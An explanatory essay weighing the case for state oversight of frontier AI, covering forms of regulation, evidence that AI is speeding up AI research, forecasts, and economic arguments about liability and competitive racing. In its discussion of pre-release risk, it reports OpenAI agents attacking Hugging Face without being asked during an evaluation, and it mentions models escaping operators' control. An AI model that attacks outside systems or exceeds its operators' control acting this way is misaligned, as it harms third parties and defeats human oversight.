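# Whether Frontier AI Warrants State Oversight, and Where the AI Industry Stands

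## What the question is and what oversight can mean

State oversight of frontier AI means any legal power of a government to inspect, set conditions on, delay or forbid the building or release of the most capable AI systems. A few companies make these systems, including the American companies Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Some of their leaders make very large claims for the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares its likely effect on policy with what nuclear weapons did to geopolitics and what the industrial revolution did to economic and social life. If he is even roughly right, the technology will affect a great many people who have no part in the companies' decisions. In December 2026, the US Congress was considering whether this gives governments a reason to step in, and with which powers.

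### Four terms

One definition of frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then put to many uses) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Today's leading model will be well behind the newest ones in two years, but any danger it posed will remain. A definition based on danger therefore comes to cover models far less capable than the leading ones, as *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out. A law that uses this definition will apply to more firms each year, while a law limited to the most capable models will always apply to a handful.

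Policymakers need something they can measure. Anthropic's legislative proposal uses a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the Trump administration's voluntary framework of June 2026 relies on a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency runs to decide which models count.

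The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The better-known term "artificial general intelligence" describes what a system can do, usually any intellectual task that a person can. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) makes the same distinction, using "transformative" to refer to the scale and speed of change, whatever abilities cause it. A system that was very good at chemistry but poor at conversation could therefore, in principle, be transformative.

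Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Since a presidential order of September 2026, however, US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence", capitalised and in two words, as their name for AI in general. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the legal definition behind the new name, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A federal agency's Super Intelligence programme may therefore involve quite ordinary software, while a senator who wants to ban superintelligence means something that does not yet exist.

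The fourth term, recursive self-improvement, is AI doing a growing share of the research that produces its successors, so that progress speeds itself up. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and quickly pass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. People now use the phrase both for a process that comes in degrees and for its end point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that the outcome was not inevitable. Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are compatible if the second is about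 the process. A legislator who wants to restrict recursive self-improvement has to choose between restricting the process, which is already part of how these companies work, and restricting the end point, which has not been reached.

### Eight forms of oversight

"Regulation" covers powers that differ enormously in what they let a government do. Roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Disclosure. A developer must publish its safety procedures and the tests it runs on its models. Amodei puts recent laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported, under this heading.
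2. Incident reporting. A developer must tell an authority promptly when something has gone seriously wrong, such as a model helping with a cyberattack or escaping its operators' control.
3. Independent audit. An outside body checks whether the developer's safety measures exist and work. A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire such auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
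4. Embedded evaluators. Outside assessors work inside the company over months, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's.
5. Government testing before release. An agency, or a private body that it authorises, tests each model for specified dangers before customers can use it. Unless the law also lets someone act on a bad result, the company has only to submit to the test.
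6. Licensing. An activity is forbidden until an authority approves it. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
7. Limits on pace. An authority caps how fast capabilities may grow, or how fast the inputs to development may. A draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, contains such a power.
8. Prohibition. The law forbids a kind of system outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed this for superintelligence, permanently, in a bill that Barrett (2026) covered in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

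Pre-release tests and release licences apply when a finished model is about to go on the market. Embedded evaluators, limits on pace and prohibition apply to training and to a company's internal use of a model. Disclosure, incident reporting and audit can cover only a company's products or everything it builds, depending on how the law is written. Lawmakers can also require tests and licences earlier. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them even to its own staff, and a legislature could require a licence to train a model.

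This matters more than it did a few years ago, because a model can now do damage before it is released. In the summer of 2026, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing AI systems, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, an inspection at release cannot prevent harm that came before it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a more general reason, which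 is that much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, while most outside tests have gone through external interfaces shortly before release.

So the list is ordered by how much a government may forbid, not by how much anyone learns. An embedded evaluator with no power to stop anything may know far more about a company than a licensing office that examines one finished model.

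Some of these arrangements also exist without any law requiring them, in which case they are not state oversight. In November 2026 Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the terms, including Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its access, but no statute required it to. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners had already signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should keep full editorial control, no AI company should own or govern them, and their pay should never depend on what they find. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them is currently voluntary for companies.

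### The argument, premise by premise

Most cases for state oversight of frontier AI come down to something like this:

1. The effects of frontier AI may be very large.
2. Those who build the systems do not bear all the losses if things go wrong.
3. The people whom the systems affect are entitled to a say.
4. A government can improve on what companies would do alone.
5. Therefore state oversight is warranted.

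A person can reject any one of the four premises and accept the rest. People who reject different premises may have little in common except that they don't accept the conclusion.

People who think the forecasts are inflated deny the first premise. When Anthropic published its account of AI building AI, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in it, along with a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic also described a future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because bigger models stop bringing worthwhile gains or because chips and electricity run short. It thought this unlikely, and expected major changes even if models never improved beyond their current level. Because the premise is only about what may happen, denying it requires being fairly confident that the effects will stay modest, not just doubting the boldest forecasts.

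The second premise concerns externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who decide. Anderljung and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* of "excessive negative externalities on society". The opposing position is that reputation, customers, lawsuits and competition for staff already make companies careful enough. Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". But he also grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and he asks for legislation in the same essay, so he evidently does not think the pressure is sufficient. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already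 said in *Paper launch*, its notice for the Anderljung paper, that industry self-regulation would increasingly fall short.

Few people explicitly attack the third premise, but many positions imply that it is false. One is that a lawful product concerns only its maker and its buyers. Another is that questions this technical belong to experts, whether in a company or in an agency. Amodei accepts the premise: "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

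The fourth premise has drawn the most resistance from people in power. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but it rejects the premise only in part, since it also set up the voluntary framework with the secret benchmark. The intellectual arguments against the premise are older than AI. Friedrich Hayek argued that regulators lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei takes both arguments seriously and adds evidence from his own company, Anthropic. He writes that under a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the compliance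 effort while the worst risks turn out to be missing from the list, and he says this has happened several times with Anthropic's voluntary rules. Rewriting such rules is much harder for a legislature than for a company.

The case for oversight depends most on the first and fourth premises. Without the first there is little to oversee, and without the fourth a government would only add its own mistakes to the companies'. The second and third are closer to alternatives. Someone who thinks companies would pay in full for every accident could still hold that the public should decide whether to run the risk, and someone who doesn't care about public consent could still want to protect bystanders.

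How much the fourth premise has to establish also depends on the form of oversight. For disclosure, a government must be able to make companies publish documents and notice when they don't. For licensing, it must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, reasonably quickly and without favouritism. One can consistently accept the argument for disclosure and reject it for licensing, and a fair amount of apparent disagreement about "regulation" arises because people have different forms of oversight in mind.

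### How other industries work

US regulators already hold powers of these kinds over other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft design, which prevents airlines from carrying passengers in it. The Food and Drug Administration can stop a company from testing a drug on people or selling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to build or run a reactor. Bank supervisors can refuse a charter or order an existing bank to stop an unsafe practice. At some large banks they work on the premises, which is the precedent Amodei cites for embedded evaluators. He thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the right comparison for now, and that weaponizable nuclear material may become the right one later. The comparison with aircraft is weakest before release, because an AI model under test may endanger strangers, while an unfinished airliner in a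 hangar does not.

### The puzzle about the industry

AI companies have sometimes supported oversight and sometimes resisted it, whereas in most of these industries one would expect companies to play down the dangers of their product and resist inspection. In July 2023 OpenAI published *Frontier AI regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, on its website. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and ways to enforce them. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, and Amodei, by his own account, had "mixed feelings" about it. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025, and in 2026 asked for mandatory testing with a government power to block a model's release.

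Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, issued its warning about self-improving AI while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune also described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause, but the company's words, as quoted in Scientific American, were milder. Anthropic wanted the option of a slowdown or temporary pause and did not ask for an immediate one. By November, when heads of rival companies were also calling for outside evaluators, Amodei described a pause as infeasible and undesirable while asking for legal speed limits.

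Part of this record is easy to explain, because the proposals differed in strength, the models became more capable, and a firm may sincerely want one rule and think another badly drafted. But a company could also welcome rules because its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, or warn that its product is enormously powerful because the warning impresses investors. A sincere company and a calculating one might have made many of the same statements, and they would be easier to tell apart once a rule threatened their interests.

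## How large the effects are, and whether size alone justifies oversight

A company can have selfish reasons for calling its technology powerful and still be right. The first premise, that the effects of frontier AI may be very large, therefore has to be judged on evidence that does not rely on the companies' word. There is now a fair amount of such evidence about the speed of AI research, but less about the economy.

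### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

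Their main measure was an index that Anthropic keeps for its own models. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. Since October 2025 this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the benchmarks in other ways, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's explanations for the fall are that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the acceleration is also invisible from outside. In *AI R&D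 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. However, Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

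Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The benchmark estimate has published support, but the 80% rests almost entirely on METR's judgement. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which counts slightly in its favour.

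METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in private, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on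 what it expected from future models.

How much help must AI be giving researchers for the overall pace to double? Far more than double, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. Then algorithms must go from half a unit a year to one and a half, three times as fast, for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
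2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. At a faster pace researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the requirement keeps climbing. Cotra's very rough figure for today is ten.

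Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve, which fits rather well, but people are poor judges of this. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took about a fifth longer with AI help but believed it had made them about a fifth faster. Newer models appear to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but that doesn't make self-reports any more reliable.

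If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. The second step is probably the weak point. In a model of this kind, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power indefinitely, but if researchers cannot get far without more experiments, the process slows. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details.

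By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, with some parts of the work becoming automated and humans still involved. Google's coding figures show how work can be partly automated without significant overall acceleration. AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, yet about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In an interview published on November 29, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Something may have changed within weeks, but he more likely meant the process of recursive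 self-improvement than its end point. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays on trend, if the problems get harder at the same time.

AI still does some research badly when it works alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. The test was an early version and covered only one technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at progress more broadly, using four measures across many developers. Three showed a trend roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the fourth showed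 no acceleration.

Most of this evidence concerns well-specified tasks, meaning those whose answers a computer can grade. These now include some of the hardest problems people have. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, on which a large body of theory had relied. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes the proof, which software has checked.

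The security results have more direct practical consequences. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how an Anthropic model, working with a single researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it yet, so the discovery did only good, but the same skill could be used to attack a system already in use.

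### Money, jobs and forecasts

Customer spending on these abilities is growing at a rate that few industries have matched. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Part of the rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

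By July the two companies together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, by Todd's count. That is about a third of one percent of US economic output, though some of the money comes from abroad. Two more years of eightfold annual growth would bring revenue to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of that output, so either growth will slow considerably or the effects will become obvious. Revenue is an imperfect measure of those effects, because competition from free models can keep prices well below what the work is worth to customers, and firms may pay for tools that turn out to be useless to them.

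The most suggestive sign in the labour market is weak hiring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they point to AI as a possible cause.

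The loss of 1.5 million jobs is only a possible effect of AI, because the estimate depends on a trend that is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Employers in 2023 were also coping with much higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom, and either could have produced the same pattern. The decline began a few months after ChatGPT appeared, long before AI agents could do much office work, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if it did, the loss would be about one job in a hundred.

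In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. Both dates assume that this happens this century. The bar is very high, since falling short in a single occupation delays the date, and AI could transform a great many professions well before then.

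Such forecasters have also recently underestimated AI progress. Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public missed by the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own prediction, bolder than most, was that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. These misses don't justify moving every distant date forward by the same proportion, because they were mainly in forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, while the forecasts for 2050 are about whole occupations, where test scores are only part of what has to change.

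### The case for modest expectations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a theory on that last point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its large effects to arrive over decades. They also count electricity as normal, so the word does not mean trivial.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Progress can be very fast at the first stage and very slow at the last. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign the building and the flow of work. Adoption is even slower in hospitals and other places where mistakes do serious harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor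 think it should be. They cite a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in practice. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They add that factors outside the model limit what intelligence can achieve. Learning whether a drug works requires patients and time, however clever the designer. In some tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance because the world is too noisy to predict. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events.

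That prediction still holds, but only just. AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a result that Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) calls a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The bots have matched the professional team but not outperformed it, and both may have reached the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor described, in which case AI reached it remarkably quickly.

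The economic figures, a third of one percent of output and at the very most one missing job in a hundred, fit the theory of slow adoption quite well, although revenue is growing faster than the theory would predict. METR's assessment is weaker evidence against the theory than it first seems, because an AI company is about the easiest place for AI to be useful. Its product is software, its experiments give measurable results within days, and no patient dies if one fails. Speed there is therefore poor evidence about speed in hospitals or courts.

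The 2026 evidence weakens the case that slow adoption will limit the danger from AI. Slow adoption delays the benefits more reliably than it delays harms such as attacks and model misbehavior. Hospitals have to adopt a diagnostic tool before it can help anyone, but an attacker doesn't need any institution's cooperation, and the HAWK result took one researcher and 60 hours. A model can also misbehave inside its developer's own systems before any customer uses it.

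Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. They argue that such policies become harder to enforce as models get cheaper and, if they succeed, leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one failure does more damage. They would rather strengthen the defences of likely targets, for instance by using AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Late in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with opponents who had published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides endorsed transparency and auditing, and agreed that governments should watch for a secret explosion in AI research. METR's work at Anthropic came close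 to this kind of monitoring, but it depended on the company's permission. So even Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the best-known case for modest expectations, support the milder forms of oversight, though they disagree with the others over licensing and prohibition.

### From large effects to a reason for delay

Suppose that the effects will in fact be very large. It does not yet follow that anyone should slow the technology down, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Say that AI brings $1 trillion of benefit a year, so that a three-month delay costs $250 billion. Say also that there is some chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world economy produces in a year. The delay is worth having if

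reduction in probability × $50 trillion > $250 billion,

which means that it must cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. These figures are purely illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones.

If AI were ten times as important, the benefit would be $10 trillion a year, the delay would cost $2.5 trillion, and the disaster would cost $500 trillion. To break even, the delay would still have to cut the probability of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, because its cost and the loss it might prevent would both be ten times as large. If the benefits grew tenfold but the possible disaster stayed the same size, the required cut would rise to 5 points, making the delay harder to justify. Greater scale strengthens the case for delay only when the possible losses grow faster than the benefits.

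The $250 billion may also be too low. If annual benefits are still growing towards $10 trillion, a three-month delay postpones all of that growth. It would eventually cost three months of benefits at the $10 trillion rate, or $2.5 trillion, ignoring the discount that economists apply to the distant future. An advocate of delay has to count delayed medicines as well as delayed revenue.

The result in the example depends mostly on the harm being irreversible. A harm that costs $1 trillion a year adds up to $50 trillion if nobody can stop it for fifty years. If someone can switch the system off after three months, the total is $250 billion. That equals the cost of the delay, so the delay would break even only if it turned certain harm into certain safety. This is why people who worry about AI escaping human control, or about a pandemic that someone designed with its help, reach such different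 conclusions from people who are thinking of faulty products, which a company can recall.

The case for the delay also depends on the probability of disaster, which people disagree about and the example cannot settle. On the example's numbers, the delay must lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points to break even. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% therefore cannot support the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% needs the delay to remove only a twentieth of the risk. The delay also helps only if someone uses the time. If one model in a hundred would cause the disaster, three months of testing would have to catch half of those models, and somebody would have to act on the result, for the delay to break even.

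There is no record of past cases from which to calculate such a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy, and they have a point, since well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. But governments still have to choose, even if they decline to estimate. A government that lets companies go ahead is in effect judging that the risk is low enough, and it has no better basis for that than for judging the risk too high.

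### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is hard to object to, but it settles little because it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to frontier AI, a strong version would forbid a company from releasing a model, or perhaps from training it, until the company had shown that the model was safe.

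The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle defeats itself. Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids the precaution along with the activity. A drug regulator that waits for more trials protects some patients from side effects but lets others die without the drug. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and tend to overlook those that come from doing nothing new. The HAWK discovery is an example, since a rule keeping the model from security researchers would have made one kind of attack less likely but left a weak standard in line for adoption.

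Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He would compare the worst outcome of each option and lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For AI, this favours caution if the worst result of waiting is a few lost years of growth. Opponents of delay answer that the worst result is a hostile state developing advanced AI first, which they also regard as a catastrophe. The rule does not settle this disagreement, because applying it requires judging which disaster is worse and whether both are realistic.

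This difficulty is much smaller for cheap measures. If an independent audit cost $1 billion and delayed nothing, then on the same invented numbers it would have to cut the probability of the $50 trillion disaster by only 0.002 percentage points to justify its cost. It might also narrow the disagreement about that probability, which a delay without inspection would not. The possible size of the effects is a good reason to find out more, but it falls well short of a complete argument for licensing or limits on pace.

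It is also not yet an argument for involving the state. A company that stood to bear the whole $50 trillion loss and collect the whole $1 trillion a year would have a strong incentive to do these calculations itself and to delay when the results justified it.

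## Why companies' own incentives may not be enough

An AI company whose system did $50 trillion of damage could pay for only a small fraction of it, and most of the value of a good system goes to the people who use it. Both the unpaid damage and the benefit to users are externalities. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. Its owner counts wages and coal as costs but not the lost catch of fishermen downstream, and so pollutes more than an owner who had to pay for the lost fish.

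Externalities can also be positive. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while nearly all the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, private companies have too little reason to develop it, and a government might want to subsidise them. But a company can invest too little in a technology and still be too careless with it, and the case for oversight is about that carelessness. A drug maker, for example, may develop too few medicines and also test them badly.

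### Liability ends where the assets end

The law usually deals with external costs by making whoever causes the harm pay for it. A company that expected to pay for every accident would weigh precautions against the full harm they prevent. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this incentive weakens when a company is "judgment proof," meaning that it owns less than a court could order it to pay. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have.

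Suppose a firm chooses a level of care x. Care costs c(x), the chance of a disaster is p(x), the harm would be H, and the firm's assets are A. The firm minimises

c(x) + p(x) · min(H, A),

while society would minimise

c(x) + p(x) · H.

The two expressions differ only when the harm exceeds the assets. Take a firm with $500 billion, a possible disaster costing $5 trillion, and a precaution that costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. (These numbers are invented.)

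| In billions of dollars | Cost of precaution | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, without the precaution | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm, with it | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Society, without the precaution | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Society, with it | 20 | 50 | 70 |

A firm declines to spend $20 billion on a precaution that would save society $50 billion, because it would save the firm only $5 billion in expected liability.

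A firm would need assets of $2 trillion before this precaution paid for itself. Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion in 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, first passed $2 trillion in 2024, so the problem is worse for companies that only do AI. Even a $2 trillion firm would refuse a precaution costing $30 billion, though society would gain from it. Market value also overstates what victims could collect. Shareholders can lose all of it, which is what matters for their incentives, but much of an AI company's value comes from hoped-for future profits, which a court cannot sell after a catastrophe.

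The limit also affects whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The equivalent decision for an AI company is whether to train a certain model.

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing for the harm. In the example, the $500 billion firm would pay $20 billion for the precaution but expect to pay only $10 billion in damages without it, so it would still decline. A firm with just over $1 trillion would take the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would need $2 trillion. However, MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment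 Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, as most AI safety work does. Negligence also requires a court to know what proper care would have been, and AI developers themselves disagree about that.

In the model, the firm cares only about money, which is unfair to some of the people involved. Several heads of AI companies have said that they fear a catastrophe, and they would suffer from one like everyone else. These motives give firms more reason to prevent one, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

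### What a rival does to a careful company

A company that wants to be careful also has to think about competitors. Suppose two firms each choose whether to finish their safety work before releasing a model or to race ahead without it. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

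If B is careful, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose an authority imposes a penalty of 3 on any firm that races. Against a careful rival, racing now brings a firm 5 instead of 8, while being careful brings 6. Against a rival that races, racing brings 0 instead of 3, while being careful brings 1. Care is now better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if the authority caught every racer, but a penalty of 3 works only if it catches more than two in three. Both firms gain from the rule, since each ends up with 6 rather than the 3 it would get if both raced. A company can therefore sincerely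 ask for a law requiring care that it would not take on its own.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies feel this pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement appears in a court complaint covered in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The signatories know the industry from the inside, but they were also asking governments to support a global slowdown, and the claim of competitive pressure helps make that case.

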